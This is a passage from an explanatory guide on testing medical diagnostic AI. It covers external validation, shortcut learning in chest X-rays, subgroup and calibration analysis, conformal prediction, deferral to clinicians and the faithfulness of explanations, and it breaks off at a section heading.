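Readers can judge a study's design only if the authors describe it. STARD, last revised in 2015, is a checklist of what to report in an accuracy study. The 2021 protocol for an AI version, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that it was hard to judge or compare studies of diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance.

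*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum reporting requirements for these studies. Its STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist requires authors to identify the study as AI-centred and give at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. They must also state the intended use, whether the test is new or established, and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. The workflow matters because a sensitivity that is acceptable for software that sorts a queue may be too low for software that decides alone.

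STARD-AI also requires authors to state their hypotheses. In the IDx-DR trial, the stated hypotheses show readers that the formal test was against 75%, not 85%. But STARD-AI covers only reporting and sets no minimum standard for the study itself, so a study with only six normal eyes could comply if its authors reported the number.

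## Testing at new hospitals, on new patients and for misleading cues

A system can do well in a careful accuracy study and still fail at a nearby hospital where the patients, machines and record-keeping are different. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. To measure its effect, testers run the system on patients from other places and periods, change one property of the input at a time, and score groups of patients separately.

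### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Patients differ even between hospitals with the same entry criteria. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model ranked patients better at the cancer centres, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90 to 0.95 there and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

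A model's AUC can be lower on new patients simply because they are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that fall occurred because the outside patients were more alike.

Staff also record the same information differently. The share of patients with ovarian tumours recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement can make a model perform worse if it was trained on less careful measurements.

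Even the definition of the disease can vary. US hospitals use several official definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three of these definitions. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. If a vendor reports an AUC of 0.94 and a hospital measures 0.85, the difference might therefore come from the definition of sepsis rather than a fault in the software.

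### External validation by place and by time

External validation means testing a model on patients from places or periods whose data were not used to build it. To test it in a new place, investigators choose a new hospital like those where the model will be used, enrol patients by the original criteria, and establish their diagnoses by the original reference standard. They run the model unchanged, at its original threshold, and compare the results with the earlier ones. If accuracy has dropped, they check whether differences in the mix of patients or in how staff take measurements can explain it.

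To check whether a model works on later patients, evaluators test it on patients who arrived after the last training record. A random split would hide any change over time, because it puts old and new records in both the training and test sets.

Testing over time showed that EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues report results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so investigators who looked only at the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

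Testing a model at one outside hospital gives little idea of how it will do at the next. Researchers tested a model predicting death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found an average AUC of 0.77. In a new group, the AUC could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, a range that runs from poor to good. As a rule of thumb, each test also needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, usually the people with the disease.

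Accuracy often drops when models are tested on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models did worse on such data, with a drop of more than 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in almost a quarter of the studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders*, a 2026 review, reports that accuracy and sensitivity fell by 10 to 30 percentage points in some studies. *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) reports that specificity often falls most in radiology, which means more false alarms.

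### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involves a model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught only 183 cases in which doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

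Much of the gap came from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides define sepsis differently. Epic's calculations do seem right under its own definition, but a warning is only useful if it comes before the doctor has noticed the sepsis.

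The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order works as a shortcut.

The model also performed poorly at some hospitals outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model. In one of them, the AUC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

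In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston.

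| Study | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Patel and colleagues, three studies combined | 1 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, unadjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

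The 2021 study defined sepsis differently from the studies of version 2, but the improvement is real, because version 2 did better at all four health systems in the study that ran both versions on the same patients. Still, most alerts are false. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more sepsis than it expected.

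The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition before the model had a usable score. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan to about 42%. Many of these patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, so an alert might have added little, but a hospital should know that the model doesn't cover them.

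It is also unclear how far version 2 still depends on doctors' suspicions. When the 2026 study counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the lactate order, their AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In the 2026 study doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted orders that count towards the definition of sepsis and so made the model look more accurate. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians.

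Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger gap by changing only the scoring method. The AUC of 0.86 is based on one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, in the whole stay. When they instead tested how well each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

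### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Images can contain clues to where they were taken. Zech and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three US institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In more than 99.9% of cases, a neural network could tell which of these two institutions had taken the X-ray.

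In the pooled data, most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH, so a rule that used only the hospital's name had an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places but 0.82 on images from Indiana. Training on more hospitals therefore doesn't reliably make a network accurate at new ones, and it can let the network use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis if the disease is much more common at one training hospital than at the others.

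During the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data combined in this way. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps often highlighted lettering and the edges of the picture, outside the lungs.

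A shortcut can also come from treatment. In a pneumothorax, air collects around the lung and makes it collapse, and doctors often drain the air through a tube in the chest. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one widely used public dataset already had this tube. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, scored the cases separately and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

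This shortcut can survive an external test, because other hospitals use chest drains too. Testers have to suspect it and label the drains.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the tester changes one property of the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property that differs between hospitals, such as noise, brightness, cropping or lettering in the corner.
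2. Make copies of the test images with that property altered at several strengths, and have a clinician confirm that the diagnosis is still visible.
3. Run the locked model on the originals and the copies.
4. Count the patients whose result changes at each strength, as well as the overall accuracy.

The last step needs counts of both the correct answers that become wrong and the wrong answers that become correct. Suppose that cropping X-rays from 1,000 patients causes 40 changes of the first kind and 35 of the second. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but 75 patients get a different result because of the cropping, which has nothing to do with their health.

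Testers can also remove the evidence a model should be using. If the model still recognises pneumonia after they black out the lungs, it must be using something else in the picture.

Scanner type is harder to alter convincingly on a computer. The best test is to examine the same people on two machines, as the makers of IDx-DR did with two cameras and 24 people. This is slow, however, and with X-rays or CT it exposes people to extra radiation. An easier method is matching, in which testers compare ill and healthy patients whose images came from the same kind of scanner.

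Van Calster and colleagues describe a network trained to find hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78. When testers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight for height, recent falls and pain, the AUC was 0.67. This drop is not necessarily a fault, since old age and falls do make a fracture more likely. But when they also matched on scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, the AUC fell to 0.52, which suggests the network had learned very little about what a fracture looks like.

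Stress tests take few resources and can show the cause of a failure, which an external test often can't. However, a new scanner changes noise, contrast and resolution together, and a model that stays accurate when each one changes separately may not stay accurate when all three change at once.

### Scoring by subgroup

A system with a good overall result can still work badly for one group of patients. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Few of them had sepsis, and it is fairly easy to give most of them low scores, which raises the overall AUC.

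To score a model by subgroup, investigators choose the groups before the test, run the model at one threshold, and report each group's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. This is difficult because some groups contain very few people with the disease. This table uses counts and sensitivities from Tuttle and colleagues, with intervals from the standard formula for a proportion.

| Group | Hospital stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
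|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 22–48% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 54–63% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 63–71% |
| White | 20,029 | 775 | 63% | 60–66% |
| Black | 4,015 | 77 | 60% | 49–71% |

Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups. The estimates are close, but performance could be anywhere from about 15 points worse to 8 points better for Black patients than for White patients. The study included 4,015 hospital stays by Black patients. It would have needed about 19,000, with about 370 sepsis cases among them, to measure sensitivity among Black patients to within 5 points.

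The difference by age is too large to be due to chance. The model missed almost two thirds of the sepsis cases in adults under 34, although its AUC was higher for them (0.87) than for patients over 69 (0.75). It ranks young patients well by risk, but few of them reach the alert threshold. Young patients who trigger an alert are more likely to have sepsis than older patients who do (23% against 14%), so the threshold might be lowered for the young.

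Even a confidence interval can mislead when very few patients have the condition. Dutta and colleagues had one sepsis case among 1,397 obstetric admissions under one definition, and report an AUC of 0.04 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Under another definition, also with one case, the AUC was 0.80 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.81. Dutta and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling their own data. If the data contain only one patient with sepsis, every resample that can be scored contains that same patient, so the interval doesn't show how much the AUC might change with a different one.

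Testing many groups risks finding differences that are due to chance. Among 20 groups with no real differences, one will on average look unusual at the 95% level, so investigators should check a surprising result on new patients before acting on it.

### Missed disease and fairness corrections

Under-diagnosis, or calling ill people healthy, is especially harmful in groups that already get less care. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, trained networks on large public X-ray collections and measured how often the networks reported "no finding" for patients who had one. This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and those insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Software extracted the labels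 from radiologists' reports, so labelling errors may have created some of these differences or hidden others.

Newer imaging models known as foundation models have the same problem. They learn from very large datasets and can do many tasks, including some for which they had no labelled examples. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these models with radiologists on chest X-rays. The models under-diagnosed marginalised groups more than the radiologists did, with the highest rates among patients in more than one of these groups, such as Black women. A model can therefore match experts' average accuracy but make its errors on different patients.

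Developers can try to correct a gap between groups by retraining the model or setting a separate threshold for each group, but a correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. Suppose that at one hospital a threshold of 50 for men and 40 for women catches 90% of cases in both groups. At a second hospital, women come in earlier in the disease and have lower scores, so the same thresholds might catch 90% of the men's cases but only 75% of the women's.

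In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) could reduce a model's performance gaps between patient groups on data from the source where they had trained it, but the improvement often did not hold on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new sites. A hospital therefore has to repeat the subgroup test on its own patients, even if the vendor has corrected the model.

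### One general test or many local ones

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that passing a test at a few outside hospitals shows too little about how a model will perform at the next one. Investigators often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. Many models also rely on how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests. Youssef and colleagues doubt that such a model could, or even should, work equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

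They propose instead that each hospital test the model on its own past records, run it silently on current patients, adjust it with the data collected, and repeat the test over time.

This is expensive. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging* recommends a separate computing system outside the clinical one, and lists patient privacy, intellectual property and the different needs of each model as obstacles. Small hospitals also need longer to collect enough cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had about 1,850 usable sepsis cases in a little over a year, so it could collect the bare minimum of 100 in three weeks. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so each might need almost a year to reach that minimum, and much longer to test any subgroup.

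Shared testing spreads the cost. The Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group, has certified a partnership that tests models on data from medical schools in New York and Atlanta. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the partnership can't do a hospital's local validation. In UC San Diego's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health calls national testing laboratories necessary but not sufficient, because even representative data may not reflect his patients.

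Local adjustment also makes evidence from other hospitals harder to use, because a model retrained at 100 hospitals is in effect 100 different models. It is also unclear how much the adjustment helps. The unadjusted sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 near Boston, within the range of the adjusted models, but none of these studies ran both versions on the same patients.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, which seems the most sensible. A model built for one hospital needs tests on that hospital's later patients and a silent trial, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs tests across hospitals. Vendors should pay for the tests across hospitals, because they sell the same product to everyone and can find enough patients from small patient groups. Each hospital would then only need to check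 that the threshold, the alert rate and the accuracy hold for its own patients. This check could be short for software tied to one model of camera, but a sepsis model that depends on when staff order blood tests needs a much longer one.

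## Testing stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Many diagnostic models give a probability of disease, which clinicians may use to decide who needs a biopsy or a second opinion. Testers therefore need to check the probabilities as well as the yes-or-no results. If a system can refer cases to a clinician, testers also need to check whether it refers the ones it would get wrong.

### Calibration

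A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Among patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the disease. To test this, investigators run the locked model on patients with known diagnoses, group them by stated risk, and count how many in each group have the disease. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Average stated risk | Patients | Cases expected | Cases observed | Observed risk |
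|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 40 | 10% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70% |

The model predicts nearly the right number of cases (270 expected, 250 observed), but its risk estimates are too extreme. Among patients given a 5% risk, 10% are ill, and among those given a 90% risk, only 70% are.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group:

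0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06

So the stated risks are off by 6 percentage points on average. This number depends on how the investigators define the groups, and it doesn't show whether the stated risks are too high or too low.

The calibration slope and intercept don't need groups. Investigators convert each risk r to log odds, log(r / (1 − r)), and fit

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds of the stated risk

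The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. To get the intercept, investigators fix b at 1 and fit only a, which should be 0. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average. In the example, the slope is about 0.6 and the intercept is about −0.16.

Real models can be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for predicting blocked coronary arteries that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04. Shifting a stated risk of 50% by that intercept lowers it to about 26%.

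A model can have a good calibration slope and intercept and still be wrong for some range of risks, so investigators should also plot observed risk against stated risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise curve.

A good ROC curve doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because the curve depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a developer divided every predicted risk by 100, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but no patient would seem to need treatment. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), the ovarian cancer model ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted.

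Poor calibration can change who gets treatment. The 2019 paper compares two models of ten-year heart risk on two million UK patients. Their AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the first model was well calibrated and the second overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second 206.

Calibration isn't enough either. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't help a doctor identify who is ill. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, though. A hospital with enough local cases can use the fitted a and b to correct the stated risks. This won't change the ranking as long as b is positive.

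### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's output does more good than harm. If p is the risk at which a clinician would act, then

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

where TP and FP are the true and false positives and N is the number of patients. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

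The system in the earlier prevalence example found 90 cases among 10,000 people and raised 495 false alarms. With p = 10%, its net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0495 × 1/9 = 0.0035, which is equivalent to finding 35 cases per 10,000 people with no false alarms. Acting on nobody scores 0 and acting on everybody scores about −0.10, so the system is useful here. But if the next step were dangerous enough that doctors would take it only for patients with at least a 20% chance of disease, the same results would score −0.003, and it would be better not to use the system.

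The ADNEX model helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. At a risk threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive operation. The gain is small because almost half the women had cancer, and the AUC of 0.91 does not show this. Clinicians from different countries put the right threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, so Van Calster and colleagues plotted net benefit across that range as a decision curve. At every threshold plotted, the model had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one.

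A decision curve is also useful when other measures disagree. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two prostate cancer models, where the one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated. Neither AUC nor calibration shows which model would lead to better decisions about biopsies.

Net benefit still depends on which patients are in the test sample. It can't exceed the prevalence of the disease in that sample, so a figure from a sample with a higher share of ill patients than an ordinary clinic doesn't carry over to that clinic.

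### Conformal prediction

A 60% probability of pneumonia doesn't tell a clinician which other diagnoses to keep in mind. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of diagnoses that includes the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, which works with any trained model:

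1. Collect cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training, for example 499 of them.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (499 + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up if necessary. For an error rate of 10%, this is the 450th smallest. It becomes the cut-off.
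4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and list those that don't exceed the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot in the lung and 5% for a collapsed lung, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The method works because the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 500 places among the old scores, so it has a 450 in 500 (90%) chance of being within the cut-off. This is true even if the model is poor, but the lists are then too long to be much use. The 90% is an average over many possible sets of held-out cases. For a single set of 1,000, Angelopoulos and Bates put the true figure typically between 88% and 92%.

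The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of the 499. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) points out that, in brain imaging, distribution shift between hospitals can break this assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports that the lists included the right grade about as often as intended on images from the original source, but less often on two outside collections. On one of these, the failures were concentrated in severe disease, where a wrong list does the most harm.

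Setting a new cut-off on local cases can restore the guarantee. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* set one using 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested it on another 1,000. The lists included the right cell type 90.2% of the time against a target of 90%, and 94.6% against a target of 95%.

Even when the assumption is true, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. A list that is always right for 90% of patients and always wrong for the other 10% meets a 90% target. Less extreme versions occur in practice. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* found that the standard method was right for exactly 90% of 4,900 pneumonia images overall, but for 84% of one class and 92% of the other.

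One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group. With a 90% target, the formula needs at least nine held-out cases from a group to give any cut-off, and far more to give a stable one. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that, on hospital records, methods of protecting subgroups often made the lists much longer. Testers should at least measure each important group separately. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which audits forecasts for Alzheimer's disease, named the highest-risk subgroup for characteristics such as age and education before looking at any results.

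A list can also mislead by including unlikely classes alongside the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists for cervical cells with several experts' labels for the same cells. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. A clinician who took every entry seriously might order unnecessary tests.

### Abstaining and referring to a clinician

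A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can leave difficult cases to a clinician. To test these estimates, investigators sort the cases by the model's confidence and plot the error rate against the share of cases it handles. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it handles only the 800 it is most confident about, it might get 24 wrong, or 3%. With the top 500, it might get 5 wrong, or 1%. If its confidence were uninformative, the error rate would stay near 8% however many cases it passed on.

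This curve does not show what happens to the referred cases. The model would have got 56 of the 200 referred cases wrong, so referral reduces the total number of errors only if clinicians get fewer than 56 wrong. They may not, since a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for them.

The number of referrals can be large too. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* tested models that looked for other illnesses in patients' records. The models had to refer about half the patients to raise the F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) from 0.70 to 0.82 on the cases they kept.

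CoDoC, a system from Google and its partners, takes the clinician's accuracy into account when deciding whether to refer a case (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, preprint 2022, final version 2023). It works on top of a diagnostic model without retraining it. Developers give CoDoC past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it refers new cases to the clinician in the score ranges where the clinician does better.

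The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram there, with a third if necessary. The table shows two settings of CoDoC that refer doubtful cases to this process.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
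| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting for fewer false alarms, human readings fell by about two thirds, from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

CoDoC didn't always help. The researchers also tried it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data from Dhaka. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, which were the most accurate, even the best possible rule based on the confidence score, fitted to the test cases themselves, was hardly better than the AI alone. Estimating this upper limit is a useful check before a hospital pays for a referral system. All these workflows were simulated on old cases, so they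 don't show how radiologists would read if they saw only the cases that the AI had passed on.

A Dutch study from 2025 used a simpler rule. The AI decided alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest, as AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* explains. The researchers applied this rule to 41,469 mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, radiologists would still have read 61.9% of them, with cancer detection and recalls comparable to double reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer screening* shows the only one of the 332 cancers found at screening that the AI would have confidently missed, in a woman of 52. Under this rule, no radiologist would have looked at her mammogram. In RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, one of the researchers, Verboom, calls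 for further research, ideally a trial on new patients.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to choose between three lung diseases usually has to divide a total probability of 100% among those three, even if the scan shows a fourth disease or another part of the body. It can therefore assign very high confidence to its answer for a scan unlike anything in its training data, and a rule that refers only low-confidence cases will not refer it.

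Developers can add a detector that scores how far each input differs from the training data and rejects inputs that score above a cut-off. They can set the cut-off using familiar cases, for example so that the detector rejects 5% of them. This limits how many ordinary cases it rejects, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it accepts. A rare tumour may change only a small patch of an X-ray, while a new scanner changes the whole image slightly. The detector may then accept the X-ray with the tumour and reject scans from the new machine that differ only in harmless ways.

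When no diagnosis is within the cut-off, conformal prediction returns an empty list, which serves as a partial warning. The white blood cell study treats an empty list, or one with several cell types, as a reason for a pathologist to examine the cell. But an unfamiliar cell that resembles a common type can still produce a single confident but wrong answer.

To measure how often the detector misses unsuitable inputs, testers need inputs that the system should reject, such as scans of children for a model trained on adults, or scans showing a disease left out of the training data. They should count how many the detector accepts and how many of those get a confident diagnosis. The result applies only to the kinds of input they tried, so a detector that rejects every child's scan may still accept a scan showing a rare tumour the model wasn't trained on.

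### Confidence stated by language models

Language models can state their confidence in an answer, and testers can compare this with how often they are right. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of openly available models on questions about medical images. All the models were overconfident, and larger ones were no better calibrated. Overconfidence was greater on open-ended questions than on questions that limited the possible answers.

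Overconfidence of this kind may be fixable, because testers can learn that answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time and correct for it. More worryingly, *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that on hard clinical questions, the confidence of two small models was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, even after training meant to improve it. Correcting the percentages cannot fix this, and referring the least confident answers to a doctor would work no better than referring answers at random. Both studies used open models, and the second used only models with 4 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

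Not all language models are overconfident. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most of the test conditions, with an average stated confidence of 75–85%. But on cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, it got 44% right with an average confidence of 73%. The paper treats this as a serious local failure, though the 44% represents only four correct answers out of nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 79%, so the true accuracy could be as high as the stated 73%. The result is a good reason to test many more ambiguous cases, since doctors are most likely to ask for a second opinion on those.

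## Testing whether explanations are true to the model

A stated probability gives the likelihood of a diagnosis but not the model's basis for it, so many systems also give an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it agrees with what a clinician would expect. Suppose a model recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain, the shortcut described earlier. A heatmap that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, and useful because it exposes the fault. If the heatmap highlighted the edge of the lung instead, it would look right to a radiologist but hide the fault.

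### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations of a model's output on medical images and heart traces are heatmaps. An attribution method produces the heatmap by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Another method, occlusion, covers one part of the image at a time and measures how far the model's score drops.

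Some systems instead show past cases whose images the model treats as most similar to the new patient's. Concept methods include TCAV, the test for known clinical signs described earlier. A counterfactual is an altered version of the patient's own image or trace that would get a different diagnosis. Language models can also generate written explanations of their answers.

*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) applied heatmaps, a counterfactual and concepts to one model that detects atrial fibrillation, a condition in which the P wave, a small wave before the QRS complex, usually disappears. Four of six heatmap methods highlighted the P wave in the same ECG, and the other two highlighted different places. For the counterfactual, a second network altered an ECG until the model's probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.05% to 77%. The altered ECG had a weaker P wave and a less regular rhythm, as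 a cardiologist would expect, but also some changes in shape with no clear link to the disease.

Jang and Jo take the agreement between the four heatmaps as a sign that the model relies on the P wave. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single ECG and all six methods use the model's gradients, so several could share the same error. The concept test gives somewhat better support, because the score for atrial fibrillation stayed above 0.5, the level expected by chance, in every layer tested.

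### Comparing heatmaps with the regions experts use

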